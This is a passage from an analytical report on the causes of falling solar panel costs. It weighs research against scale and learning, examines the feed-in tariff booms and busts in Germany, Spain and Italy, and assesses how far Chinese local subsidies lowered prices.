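The low figure for learning-by-doing is consistent with the experience curve, because the curve covers everything that improves as production grows. The figure also depends on what counts as research. For example, solar manufacturers adopted wire saws in the 1980s. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, estimate that replacing the older saws cut the cost of a module from $29 to $24 a watt, mostly by wasting less silicon. But early wire saws were slow with thin wafers, which also broke more easily, and their wire and abrasives cost more than the older saws' supplies until the mid-1990s. Manufacturers had to adjust the speed,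 tension and abrasive fluid before they got the full benefit, and that work could reasonably count as either research or learning-by-doing.

If learning-by-doing produced half the savings from wafer area and silicon use, its share would rise from 7% to about 20%. Research could account for 35% to 70%, depending on how the other materials are also classified. Research remains the largest cause before 2001 in every version Kavlak and colleagues tried, but after that, economies of scale are a larger cause in some versions.

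Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall in cost to policies that create markets, such as feed-in tariffs. They count all the savings from scale and learning-by-doing and half the savings from research, reasoning that growing markets gave companies an incentive to do their own research. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes roughly 30% to government-funded research. Trancik told MIT News that researchers could now determine whether such policies drove technological improvement, and by how much.

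That seems too confident. Kavlak and colleagues could not separate the results of public and private research, so they compared spending and assumed that a dollar of either bought equal progress. Public and private budgets were similar in several datasets, but most of these covered renewables or energy as a whole. Gambhir and colleagues cite an estimate for solar alone in which the public share fell from 80% in the early 1980s to less than 10% in 2008. If 20% of research gains were private before 2001 and 90% afterwards, the share credited to market-creating policy would fall from about 60% to 44%. This probably overcorrects, since the public share must have been falling during the 1980s and 1990s. Even if private research achieved nothing, which is implausible, scale and learning-by-doing would still give market-creating policy roughly 30%.

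Spending shares may also be a poor guide to results. Nemet (2012) reports in *Solar Photovoltaics* that government and university programmes produced 10 of 16 breakthroughs in cell efficiency. Moving those cells from the laboratory into mass production was still difficult and took companies years.

A larger problem is that crediting policy with the 60% means assuming it caused all of the market's growth. Some customers would have bought panels anyway, such as the operators of remote telecoms equipment and marine buoys. Most of the fall in cost, measured in dollars, also came before 2001, when large subsidy programmes had only just begun. The 60% is better understood as the share of savings that came from changes a growing market can affect. How much of that growth would have happened without subsidies can't be worked out from the cost equation.

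### An earlier breakdown

In *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (2005; journal version 2006), Nemet attributed 43% of the fall in module prices between 1980 and 2001 to factory size, 30% to efficiency and 12% to the price of silicon. Kavlak and colleagues attribute only 8% to factory size for the same years.

Much of the gap comes from different data on how large factories were. In Nemet's data, the average factory grew from 0.125 MW a year to 14 MW, a factor of 112. Kavlak and colleagues started from 1 MW and counted modules instead of megawatts, so that higher output per module didn't count as factory growth. By that measure, factories grew less than fivefold. Nemet also applied economies of scale to the whole cost of a module, whereas Kavlak and colleagues excluded materials. Nemet left out non-silicon materials because they seemed far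 cheaper than silicon, but Kavlak and colleagues estimated that these materials cost $9.17 a watt in 1980, almost as much as the silicon.

Kavlak and colleagues' approach looks better on the last two points, since a larger factory doesn't need less glass per module. But the effect of scale is uncertain. Nemet assumed a 12% saving per doubling of factory size, based on an exponent from the semiconductor industry. Gambhir and colleagues note that one statistical study found about the same saving, another found 4%, and a third found no long-run saving.

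Routine learning appears to have been a minor cause in both breakdowns, even though some changes are classified differently in each. For example, Nemet counts larger wafers mainly as learning, and Kavlak and colleagues count them as research. Nemet also points out that Mitsubishi went from making no panels in 1997 to making 12 MW a year in 2000. A company with almost no experience could evidently build a large factory if it expected enough customers.

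Nemet also estimates that a change in customers accounts for $22 of the $49 fall in the average price from 1975 to 1979, in 2002 dollars. In 1974 satellites made up 96% of the market, and their panels cost 2.5 times as much per watt as panels used on the ground. By 1979 satellites made up only 36%. Satellite panels had to last 20 years, while panels on the ground in the mid-1970s lasted between six months and two years, so part of the early fall in price came from selling a worse product. Panels later improved in ways that dollars per watt do not capture. One leading manufacturer's warranties went from 5 years before the mid-1980s to 25 years in 1999.

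### Since 2012

Wafers have grown from about 15.6 cm a side in 2012 to between 18 and 21 cm in many current modules. Manufacturers now slice them with wires coated in diamond grit, which cut faster and waste less silicon than the older wires that carried a loose abrasive. Newer cell designs such as PERC and TOPCon add very thin layers to the wafer's surfaces, where electrons would otherwise be lost before reaching a contact. Researchers used thin oxide layers this way in laboratory cells in the 1980s, decades before such designs became standard in factories. Typical new modules convert about 22% of the light that hits them into electricity.

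In the 2018 equation, raising efficiency from 15.2% to 22% cuts the cost per watt by 31% if nothing else changes. The larger wafers would save another 9 to 16% of the 2012 cost. Together, these savings don't come close to explaining current prices. Kavlak and colleagues also calculated that if factories grew tenfold, yield reached 100% and every other variable improved by 25%, the cost would fall to 44% of its 2012 level, or about 48 cents a watt. Chinese export prices in July 2026 were roughly 8 cents a watt after adjusting for inflation.

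Silicon accounted for only 14 cents a watt in 2012, and yield had little room to improve. Most of the remaining fall in price must therefore have come from cheaper non-silicon materials, lower factory costs and thinner margins. In a 2025 paper, Kavlak and colleagues studied non-silicon materials between 2010 and 2018 and found that discounts for bulk buying and having suppliers clustered near factories saved more than any single invention. They offer this result only as a demonstration. They divided the savings in each category of material equally among all the possible causes, which favours causes that apply to many categories.

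The same paper lists 81 innovations that affected the cost of solar systems, about half of them in modules. Many came from other industries, especially semiconductors and electronics, and solar companies adapted them. For example, silver paste made for electronic circuits mostly didn't suit silicon cells, so the solar industry had to develop its own. Work done for other purposes contributed a lot to making panels cheap, and a technology that can't draw on such work might improve more slowly under the same subsidy.

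### Installation and paperwork

Modules improved much faster than the work of installing them. *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution* (Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues, 2023) applies the same approach to complete solar systems. It distinguishes soft costs (the costs of designing, permitting and installing a system) from soft technology (the practices behind that work). According to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*, the cost of an installed system has fallen by more than 99% since 1980, and better soft technology contributed only 10 to 15% of the fall. Soft costs now typically make up 35 to 64% of a system's total cost.

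Soft costs fell largely because the equipment improved. When modules are more efficient, installers have fewer of them to carry and bolt down for the same output. Module efficiency doubled between 1980 and 2017, which cut system costs by 17%, and about 40% of that saving was in soft costs.

Manufacturers sell modules worldwide, so an improvement in one country soon lowers costs in others, but permit rules and installation habits mostly stay local. MIT News reports that soft costs in Germany are about half those in the United States, and that the countries with the best practices 20 years ago are still ahead. At recent Chinese export prices, halving module prices again would cut the average cost of building a large solar plant by only about 8%.

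## How did feed-in tariffs in Germany, Spain and Italy create mass demand?

Sales figures give a good idea of how much of the solar market depended on subsidies. Germany, Spain and Italy all supported solar power through feed-in tariffs and changed the rates abruptly, and buyers reacted within months. Del Río and Mir-Artigues (2014), in *A Cautionary Tale*, a study of the Spanish boom, give the capacity each country added:

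| Megawatts installed | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 843 | 1,271 | 1,809 | 3,806 | 7,400 | 7,500 | 7,600 |
| Spain | 97 | 544 | 2,708 | near 0 | 443 | 409 | 160 |
| Italy | 12 | 77 | 345 | 712 | 2,325 | 9,304 | 3,350 |

Spain's figure for 2012 covers January to October. Spain went from the largest of these markets to almost nothing in a year, and neither the weather nor the price of panels can explain the drop.

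### How the tariff works

Under Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000, households and companies paid for their own solar systems, often with a loan. The grid operator had to connect each system and buy its electricity for 20 years at a tariff fixed when the system started up. The tariff for new systems fell by 5% a year from 2002, so a roof system connected in 2001 earned 50.6 euro cents per kWh for the full 20 years, while one connected in 2003 earned 45.7 cents.

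On the wholesale market, the electricity was worth far less than the tariff. If the operator paid 50 cents for a kilowatt-hour that sold for 5, utilities recovered the other 45 cents through a surcharge on their customers' bills, so the money did not come out of the government's budget.

A feed-in tariff also makes the high upfront cost of a solar plant easier to finance. A bank knows the price of the electricity for 20 years and can estimate the output from records of local sunshine, so small investors can borrow on terms otherwise available only to large utilities. Owners still bear the risk that their panels break, since the tariff pays only for electricity they deliver.

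### Germany's slow start

Governments first tried paying for the equipment. Japan began subsidising household solar roofs in 1994. Germany's "1,000 roofs" programme, launched a few years earlier, covered 60 to 70% of the cost and led to more than 2,200 installations by 1993, with a total capacity of only 5.3 MW. According to *The politics and policy of energy system transformation* (Jacobsson, 2005), this market was too small to justify building new factories.

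The German parliament passed its first feed-in law in 1990, mainly to support a few hundred megawatts of small hydropower. Utilities had to pay solar and wind producers 90% of the average retail price, or about 9 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Wind capacity grew from about 20 MW in 1989 to nearly 490 MW in 1995. Solar was far too expensive to benefit, but several dozen cities, beginning with Aachen, kept a small market going by having their utilities pay solar owners enough to cover their costs.

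In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998 and began offering cheap loans for 100,000 solar roofs. Buyers took up only 9 MW in 1999 because they were waiting for a better tariff. A 2000 law raised the tariff almost sixfold. *Compulsive Policy Making* (Hoppmann, 2014), a history of the German tariff, reports that yearly installations were more than 15 times as high in 2003 as in 1999.

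The Act originally covered only the first 350 MW of solar capacity, a limit parliament raised to 1,000 MW in 2002. When the loans ran out in mid-2003, investment slowed sharply, so parliament removed the limit and raised the tariff for small rooftop systems to 57.4 cents from 2004. Total capacity rose from 435 MW at the end of 2003 to almost 6,000 MW five years later. Panels cost about the same in Germany whatever the tariff, and buyers responded each time the terms changed. The evidence that subsidies created this demand is therefore much stronger than the evidence that demand made panels cheaper.

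### When panel prices fell faster than tariffs

The planned tariff cuts were meant to keep pace with falling costs. A policymaker told Hoppmann's team that the 5% rate came from typical learning rates in comparable industries. In 2009 parliament replaced it with a rate that rose if people installed more solar than expected. The cut for 2010 would be 8 to 10%, plus one percentage point if installations exceeded 1,500 MW.

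The price of a complete system then fell by 29% in a single year, from €4,225 per kilowatt at the end of 2008 to €3,000 at the end of 2009. Silicon had become cheaper, factories had too much capacity, and Spain had stopped buying.

To see what this did to investors' returns, take one kilowatt of panels on a German roof that produces 900 kWh a year, with a starting tariff of 43 cents, roughly the small-roof rate in 2009. Ignoring maintenance, ageing and tax, the annual return *r* over 20 years satisfies:

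yearly income ÷ system price = *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−20))

| | Start of 2009 | Start of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| System price | €4,225 | €3,000 |
| Tariff per kWh, after a 9% cut | 43 cents | 39.1 cents |
| Yearly income | €387 | €352 |
| Annual return | 6.6% | 10.0% |

Although the tariff fell, the investment became much more attractive. To keep the return at 6.6%, the government would have had to cut the tariff by 29%, to about 30.5 cents.

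Germans installed 3.8 GW of solar panels in 2009, more than twice the previous year's total. The new conservative-liberal government proposed cutting the tariff by about 20%, but representatives of the eastern states, where most of the solar factories were, opposed any single cut above 10%. Parliament settled on a cut of at least 10% in July 2010 and another 3% in October. Buyers rushed to connect their panels before each cut, adding about 2.1 GW just before the one in July and 1.2 GW in December, ahead of the next.

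By the start of 2012 the tariff was 40% of its 2004 level, but Germany was still installing more than 7 GW a year, against a target of 2.5 to 3.5 GW. Parliament then switched to monthly cuts and decided to end support once capacity reached 52 GW. This slowed the market, and Germany installed less than 2 GW in 2014 (Quitzow, *Solar Energy in Germany and China*, 2015). One German professor had expected the country to reach the 52 GW limit between 2014 and 2018. Germany still had not reached it in May 2020, when Energy Transition's *Germany's about to Lift Its "Solar Ceiling"* (2020) reported that the government was about to abolish the limit.

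### What Germany committed itself to pay

German solar power cost €37 million more than its wholesale value in 2001, €1.47 billion more in 2007 and €6.8 billion more in 2011. In 2000 the environment ministry expected support for all renewables to add about 0.1 cents per kWh to consumers' bills within a few years, but by 2011 the surcharge was 3.53 cents.

Each year's installations added a new set of payments lasting 20 years. A critical 2012 Project Syndicate essay cites Ruhr University research that put the total subsidy at more than $130 billion. The essay describes this as already paid, but the yearly figures show that most of it was still to be paid.

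Morris estimates in *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* that later payments were about €10 billion a year for some 40 GW of panels, an average of 30 cents per kWh. Over 20 years, that would come to roughly €200 billion. This total includes payment for the electricity itself, so the subsidy is smaller by the power's market value.

### Spain

Spain's boom began with a decree in June 2007 that raised the tariff for plants between 100 kW and 10 MW by 82%. Developers soon found that they could split a large solar farm into many small plants on the same site. These "solar orchards" earned the higher rates intended for small plants while keeping the low costs of a large project.

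The Spanish government had aimed for returns of 5 to 9% on solar projects, but Del Río and Mir-Artigues report that those in the best locations earned 10 to 15%. The strong euro made imported panels cheaper, and some banks lent the full cost of a project. Investors were also looking for somewhere to put money as the housing market stalled.

As a safeguard, the decree said that once installations reached 85% of a 371 MW target, the existing tariff would stay open for at least another 12 months while the government prepared a new one. Spain passed that threshold almost immediately. In September 2007 the government published a draft with much lower rates, and developers had a year to qualify for the old ones. That was long enough to build a solar farm, which took 6 to 12 months. Between June and September 2008, developers connected nearly 500 MW a month.

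Two of the people del Río and Mir-Artigues interviewed doubted that the deadline caused the rush, since many projects were already under way. The central government noticed the rush late. Regional governments registered most of the plants and took weeks to pass on the numbers, and there was a general election in March 2008.

The cost of supporting solar power in Spain rose from €194 million in 2007 to €2.6 billion in 2009, for about 2.5% of the country's electricity. The government controlled retail prices, so consumers' bills did not include the full cost. The electricity system borrowed to cover the shortfall, and by the end of 2012 it owed more than €29 billion, about 3% of GDP. Subsidies for other kinds of electricity also contributed to this debt.

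In September 2008 the Spanish government cut the tariff for new plants and limited how many could qualify each quarter. This stopped the boom, and in 2010 the government began cutting the income of existing plants too. It capped the hours a year for which they could receive the tariff, at 1,250 for fixed panels. It also ended payments after 25 years, later extended to 28, although the 2007 decree had promised them for a plant's whole life. Two solar investors estimated that the changes cost developers up to 30% of their revenue. In 2012 the government suspended support for all new renewable plants, and in 2013 it reduced the returns of existing ones again. Jobs in the solar industry fell from 41,700 in 2008 to fewer than 10,000 in 2012.

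### The lawsuits over Spain's cuts

Spanish courts dismissed nearly all of the investors' claims, according to *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025). Foreign investors could also take Spain to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty. *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026) counts 52 such claims over Spain's renewable energy reforms, of which Spain had lost 27. Some of the claims concern other technologies as well as solar panels.

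Investors who won awards against Spain have usually not been paid. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying one award of €101 million would be illegal state aid. Courts in the United States and Australia have nevertheless ruled for investors. In October 2026 Spain lost a case in Singapore over €291 million, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). Two days later the same outlet reported that Spain had won in Belgium and recovered €75.7 million, in *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026). Spain made its first payment in June 2025, when it paid about €32 million for an award originally won by a Japanese company. The Commission's objection did not apply to that award.

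The companies involved count 27 unpaid awards worth about €1.75 billion. Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026) puts the total at more than €2.3 billion with interest and legal costs. That is less than Spain spent on solar tariffs in 2009 alone, so the cuts may well have saved money even if Spain pays the awards in full. This comparison leaves out the higher returns that lenders may demand from a government that has broken its promises.

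### Italy

Italy paid feed-in tariffs through a series of schemes called Conto Energia ("energy account"). The second, in force from 2007, cut the tariff for new plants by only 2% a year. It had a limit of 1.2 GW, which the government raised as installations grew. The third was due to replace it at the start of 2011 and cut tariffs by around 14%.

Before that happened, a new law let plants keep the old rates if they were built by the end of 2010 and running by the end of June 2011. Developers rushed to qualify. In May 2011, after only five months, the government replaced the third scheme with a fourth, under which tariffs fell every month.

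Italy connected 9.3 GW in 2011, more than Germany did in any year in the table. About 3.2 GW of that qualified for the 2007 scheme because its owners had, at least on paper, finished building it in 2010. Italy's average tariffs that year were also 31% higher than those in Germany and Spain, although Italy has far more sun than Germany. A fifth scheme, in July 2012, set a spending ceiling of €6.7 billion, which Italy soon reached.

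### Did Germany buy a price decline or overpay?

The American energy expert Hal Harvey told the *New York Times* in 2014, "The Germans were not really buying power — they were buying a price decline." Morris quotes him and points out that Germany made up more than half of the world market between 2004 and 2007 and kept buying when other markets collapsed. A second Project Syndicate essay, written in 2012 to defend Germany, argues that no single company could have afforded solar's early years, so German consumers paid for them on everyone else's behalf.

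German demand plausibly lowered panel prices, but only after a delay. Prices hardly moved from 2004 to 2007, because demand had outgrown the supply of purified silicon. *The Economist* complained in 2006 that Germany was taking panels that sunnier countries could have used better. The high prices encouraged companies to build silicon plants and much larger panel factories, many of them in China, and prices collapsed once these opened. This fits Kavlak and colleagues' finding that larger factories were the biggest source of savings after 2001. But this evidence doesn't show how long the same expansion would have taken without Germany.

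The critics' case is easiest to make if solar panels are judged only as a way to cut German emissions. The first Project Syndicate essay puts the cost at about $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide, when a European permit to emit a tonne cost $8. It adds that the panels cut no emissions, because the European Union capped total emissions from power plants and industry, and others could use any permits Germany didn't need. A government commission of experts later made the same argument and said the tariff had not increased innovation.

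The point about the cap is right as long as governments don't tighten it in response to cheaper clean energy. But neither that point nor the cost per tonne reflects cheaper panels in the rest of the world, which Germany's defenders said were the main benefit of its subsidies. Quitzow also objects that the commission looked for innovation within Germany, when much of it was happening in Chinese factories that supplied the German market.

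A more serious criticism is that Germany could have achieved the same price decline for less money. Three-quarters of its solar capacity at the end of 2011 was less than three years old. Solar support had cost just under €2 billion a year in 2008, and about 70% of the 2011 bill was added after that, partly because wholesale prices fell. Panel prices were already dropping fast by then, and tariff cuts lagged well behind. Manufacturers needed orders, but they did not need roof owners to earn 10% instead of 6.6%. However, lower tariffs would have meant fewer orders just after Spain stopped buying, and it is hard to know how many factories would have closed.

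### Would upfront payments have cost less?

*How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (von Ditfurth and Rausch, 2025), a study for the ZEW economic research institute, examined whether Germany paid subsidies in the wrong form. It used records of solar systems that homeowners installed between 2012 and 2021. In its model, a homeowner decides each month whether to buy a system or wait, and what size to buy.

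Von Ditfurth and Rausch estimated how much homeowners valued future income by comparing their responses to cheaper panels, which save money immediately, and higher tariffs, which bring in money over 20 years. Homeowners behaved as if they faced an interest rate of 8.7% after inflation, when market rates were 2 to 3%. They treated a euro of future benefits, valued at a 3% interest rate, as worth only 67 cents. An earlier study of Belgian households had found about 50 cents.

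Homeowners discounted future tariff payments at a much higher rate than the government paid to borrow. At a 2% interest rate, the tariffs cost €7.5 billion, but homeowners valued them at only €4.8 billion. An upfront grant of €4.8 billion should therefore have persuaded the same people to buy the same systems, saving €2.7 billion, or 36%.

The saving is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The margin of error on the 8.7% runs from about 4% to 13%, and putting those rates into the same formula gives savings of roughly 15% to 50%. The study covers only systems under 15 kW without batteries, and it starts in 2012, after most of the boom. Companies building large solar farms can borrow at market rates and probably care less about being paid early. A grant also gives owners less reason to keep their panels working.

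Grants would also have been harder to sustain politically. At €3,000 per kilowatt, the 7.4 GW that Germans installed in 2010 cost about €22 billion. Grants covering half of that would have taken €11 billion from one year's budget, and the finance ministry would probably have ended the programme long before then. But a government can't easily take back a grant it has already paid, so Spanish investors would have been much safer with grants.

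### Controlling costs and keeping support

A feed-in tariff fixes the price and leaves the quantity to investors, who can put up solar panels much faster than parliaments can change laws. Cutting the tariff once a year encourages investors to rush to install panels before each cut. *Responsive Adjustment of Feed-in Tariffs to Dynamic PV Technology Development*, which models weekly installations of small German systems, concludes that Germany needed to make smaller and more frequent cuts, as it eventually did. A limit on capacity or spending controls the total cost more reliably, but developers may prepare a project only to find that no support is left. Governments can also auction a fixed amount of support, which leads to lower prices, though some winners bid too low and never build.

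Germany made many of the same mistakes as Spain but kept its promises to existing owners. It had scheduled tariff cuts from the beginning, and when these proved too small, it made further cuts for new systems within months. Germany also charged customers for the costs as they arose, through a surcharge on electricity bills. This made the surcharge a constant political issue, but it kept Germany from building up a hidden debt like Spain's. Germany was also richer and did not face the same pressure on its public finances after 2008.

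The German tariff also had powerful supporters. When the government tried to reduce payments in 1997, metalworkers, farmers and church groups demonstrated alongside environmentalists, and the proposal lost by one vote in committee. By 2011 the solar industry employed well over 100,000 people. Parliament had also exempted many energy-intensive companies from most of the surcharge, which weakened opposition from industry but left households and small businesses paying more. In Spain, by contrast, several rival associations represented the solar industry, and nearly two-thirds of its jobs at the peak were temporary.

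The same political strength made the German scheme more expensive. Representatives of states with solar factories helped limit the tariff cuts in 2010, when returns were at their highest. The surcharge lasted until 2022, when the federal budget took over the payments.

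## What did Chinese industrial policy add?

European feed-in tariffs paid for solar panels wherever they were made, and a growing share came from China. China made 14% of the world's solar cells in 2006 and 60% in 2013, according to *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation*, a critical report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Chinese governments clearly contributed to this growth. It is less clear whether their money made panels cheaper than they would otherwise have been, or mainly moved the factories to China.

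### Export factories, 2000 to 2009

*How Solar Developed from the Bottom-Up in China* (Nahm, 2023) argues that local governments built China's solar industry, and that the central government did not plan it and spent most of its effort dealing with the consequences.

Many of the founders of China's solar companies were Chinese scientists who had returned from training abroad, especially at the University of New South Wales in Australia. They bought complete production lines from Germany, so much of the technology came with the machines. American investors put about $7 billion into Chinese solar companies between December 2005 and the end of 2007. Chinese laboratories still lagged behind, but by 2007 Chinese factories were mass-producing cells at least as efficient as their competitors'.

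Local governments provided cheap land, electricity and credit, as well as tax relief. Officials' promotions depended partly on local growth and employment, so a new factory was good for an official's career even if the world already had enough factories. In Wuxi, state-owned banks lent the solar manufacturer Suntech $3.7 billion at low interest between 2005 and 2012, at the city government's request. Suntech received another $1.4 billion in tax rebates and other export support. Its success attracted entrepreneurs to the solar industry from unrelated businesses such as clothing and car repair.

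China exported more than 90% of these panels, mostly to Europe, so the early industry depended on Chinese support for factories and European support for buyers. German equipment makers did well at first, but Chinese competitors then learned to build similar machines for less. The investment needed per unit of production capacity, from silicon to modules, fell by 85% between 2007 and 2018.

### The rescue, 2009 to 2015

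By the time Spain stopped buying, China had a large export industry and almost no customers at home. The central government declared solar a "strategic emerging industry" in 2010, which encouraged local officials and state-owned banks to keep lending. These banks opened credit lines worth more than $40 billion. Companies could benefit without drawing on the money, because other lenders treated a credit line as a guarantee of repayment.

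The government also started subsidising solar buyers in China. From 2009 the Golden Sun programme covered part of the upfront cost of solar projects, and a national feed-in tariff followed in 2011. China's share of new solar installations worldwide rose from less than 1% in 2008 to nearly 30% in 2013. Chinese manufacturers supplied almost all of this market, whereas the German tariff had paid for panels from any country.

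Cheap credit allowed companies to expand while losing money. ITIF reports that the median operating margin of a group of large, mostly Chinese manufacturers was about −40% in 2011 and −30% in 2012. Suntech went bankrupt in 2013. Of 238 companies worldwide that had started making modules since 1978, 104 had left the industry by 2015, and Chinese companies were less likely to leave than similar companies elsewhere. In late 2013 the central government tried to shrink the industry by excluding about three-quarters of its more than 500 companies from domestic projects.

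### Paying for better panels

As in Germany, panel prices in China fell faster than officials cut the feed-in tariff. The government began a series of cuts in December 2015, but China still reached its 2020 installation target three years early. The government then moved towards competitive bidding.

A feed-in tariff pays for electricity, so a developer can profit from less efficient panels if they are cheap enough. The Top Runner programme, which began in 2015, reserved projects for panels above a minimum efficiency and had developers compete for those projects. Manufacturers of less efficient panels could not win these orders by cutting prices, so they had a reason to replace old production lines. The government could raise the minimum as more manufacturers caught up.

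Nahm credits the Top Runner programme with helping to lower costs and raise efficiency, and notes that power from some projects using efficient panels in western China became as cheap as conventional power. But panels were improving everywhere in these years, so this evidence does not show how much the programme sped up the improvement.

### Subsidies or larger factories?

In 2012 a Chinese module cost about 20% less than an American one. Researchers at MIT and the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory attributed one-sixth of the gap to subsidies and the rest to China's larger factories and better supply chains. ITIF rejects this distinction, arguing that companies could not have built those factories and supply chains without state-directed credit and a protected home market.

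The criticism is partly right. The one-sixth figure covers what subsidies saved on each panel in existing factories, and leaves out any factories that existed only because of subsidies. But that doesn't mean every factory depended on them. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policies, attributes the rapid fall in the cost of Chinese clean energy more to fast expansion, local suppliers and fierce competition than to subsidies. Settling how much subsidies contributed requires a comparison with places that had none.

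### Comparing Chinese cities

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026), in *Ray of Hope?*, made such a comparison within China. They searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations for city governments' solar subsidy policies and found 78. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 city regions had adopted at least one. The researchers also tracked 1,718 solar manufacturers from 2004 to 2020.

The policies fall into three groups. Production subsidies reduce the cost of manufacturing, as when Hefei offered to pay 12% of the cost of a new production line. Innovation subsidies pay for research, as when Guilin offered companies 10,000 yuan for getting a research centre certified. Installation subsidies pay people to put up panels, as when Beijing offered 1 yuan per watt.

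Cities that subsidised solar companies may have been different from the start, so a simple comparison with other cities could be misleading. The study instead uses synthetic difference-in-differences. It compares the cities that adopted a subsidy in a given year with a weighted average of cities that never adopted one, choosing the weights so that both followed the same trend before the subsidy began. Suppose solar companies in the adopting cities went from 10 patents a year to 30, while the weighted average for the other cities went from 8 to 18. The increases are 20 and 10, so the estimated effect of the subsidy is 10 extra patents a year.

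| Subsidy | Solar companies' patents | Number of solar companies | Solar revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +64% | +24% | +170% |
| Installation | +27% | +3% | +6% |
| Production | +139% | +46% | +488% |
| Production and innovation together | +189% | +51% | +1,121% |

These percentages are approximate conversions of the study's coefficients. The installation effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The largest percentages exaggerate the scale of the gains because many cities began with little or no solar industry. On average, any subsidy added about 8 patents a year and 371 million yuan in revenue per city. The effects grew over time and lasted for at least 13 years.

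Chinese companies sometimes file worthless patents to please officials, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues also weighted patents by how often later patents around the world cited them, and found similar results. They found no significant effect on design patents, which have little technical value. They also trained a classifier to recognise patents for improvements in manufacturing processes. These patents increased too, which fits the idea that companies learned from producing more.

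The method can't rule out, for example, that a city government announced a subsidy because it knew a local company was about to expand, which would not show up in the earlier trend. But the effect on companies' solar patents was about twice as large as on their other patents, and only the solar effect was statistically significant. The subsidies therefore probably did more than follow a general boom.

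The comparison also provides little evidence about whether installation subsidies work. If the city of Beijing pays people to install panels, the factories that benefit may be in Wuxi, and the study would not count their gains as an effect of Beijing's policy. The same problem arises between countries, since German feed-in tariffs helped factories in China.

### From cities to national prices

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that when a city adopted a solar subsidy, solar companies in neighbouring cities filed about 45% more patents and earned about 85% more revenue. This suggests that the subsidies did not just move companies from one city to another, which would have left the country as a whole no better off. Neighbouring cities apparently gained more from shared knowledge and suppliers than they lost to competition.

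To estimate the national effect, the researchers built a model of China's electricity sector. In each city, companies decide whether to start making solar equipment and whether to pay for innovation. Innovation lowers their own costs and, a year later, those of other solar companies. Electricity planners choose between solar and coal. The researchers did not know the size of most subsidies, so they searched for sizes at which the model reproduced the effects measured in cities. These were 16% for production, 12% for innovation and 8% for installation. The researchers then reran the model without subsidies.

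| Change from 2006 to 2020 in the model | Without local subsidies | With local subsidies | Share attributed to subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | +270% | +570% | 45% |
| Revenue | +270% | +500% | 38% |
| Price | −25% | −50% | 50% |

The headline finding that local policy explains 40 to 50% of the change in the industry comes from these shares. The first two seem slightly too low, because the researchers appear to have divided the effect of the subsidies by the final level instead of the increase. Dividing by the increase gives 53% for innovation and 46% for revenue.

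In the model built by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, subsidies made solar panels a third cheaper in 2020 than they would have been otherwise. Real panel prices fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019, to about an eleventh of their starting level. The subsidy effect is large, but on a logarithmic scale it is only about a sixth of that decline. In a summary for general readers, the researchers write that local policies explain about half of the global price decline since 2004, but this is half of the decline in their model, where prices only halved.

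Subsidies may have done more than this, because the model leaves out some of the ways panels became cheaper. In the model, a larger factory has lower costs only if its owner also innovates. Kavlak and colleagues found that larger factories were the biggest source of savings after 2001, and Chinese local governments put much of their effort into getting them built. The city data also exclude the national feed-in tariff, the Top Runner programme and any informal favours missing from published policies.

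The scenario without Chinese subsidies still includes growing demand from abroad, much of which European governments were paying for. Chinese production subsidies would probably have achieved less if Germany had not been buying panels, and Germany's feed-in tariffs would have lowered prices less without the factories.

### Were the subsidies worth the money?

Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that each $1 of local subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits. Including the value of lower carbon emissions raises the estimate to $3.24.

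The $1.65 is the increase in manufacturers' revenue, after subtracting what coal equipment makers lost. The researchers count revenue instead of profit because most of it pays for Chinese workers, machines and materials. But those workers and materials could have produced something else. If solar companies hired engineers who would otherwise have had equally good jobs, their wages are a cost of making panels, not a benefit. The 65% therefore probably overstates how much better off China became, unless many of the people and machines would have been idle.

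A separate calculation puts consumers' gain from cheaper electricity at 12% of the value they get from electricity. Energy makes up about 12% of spending, so this is equivalent to a 1.4% rise in living standards. That seems a lot for subsidies in 43 cities, as it is close to some estimates of what China gained by joining the World Trade Organization.

The researchers conclude that China should have spent more on innovation. In their model, a 75% innovation subsidy in every city, with smaller subsidies for production and installation, would have returned $5.24 per dollar at the same total cost. Subsidizing innovation returns more because other companies can learn from it. When the researchers halved this spillover, the gain to electricity consumers from the innovation-heavy policy fell from 52% to 27%, which was still about twice the gain from the actual policies.

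However, no Chinese city tried innovation subsidies on their own. Ten cities combined them with production subsidies, and the combination's effect on patents was not statistically distinguishable from that of production subsidies alone. The case for innovation subsidies is plausible, but it rests mainly on the model and on subsidies about six times larger than the model's estimate of what cities paid.

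### Did cheap silicon panels crowd out something better?

Nearly all Chinese manufacturers made panels from silicon wafers. In the mid-2000s, many American, German and Japanese companies were betting on thin-film panels, which use a thin layer of a material such as cadmium telluride. Thin-film panels were less efficient but looked likely to become cheaper. Their market share passed 10% in 2007, and some analysts expected it to reach 25 to 30% within five years. Instead, it fell to the low single digits, and 27 of 34 thin-film start-ups in one study left the industry.

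Solar patents that companies filed in the United States, Europe and Japan together peaked around 2010 and then fell sharply. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argues that Chinese subsidies caused much of this decline, because companies that sold below cost left their rivals with no profits to spend on research, and investors gave up on new designs. The two leading American manufacturers spent about 5% of their revenue on research, compared with 1 to 2% at Chinese companies.

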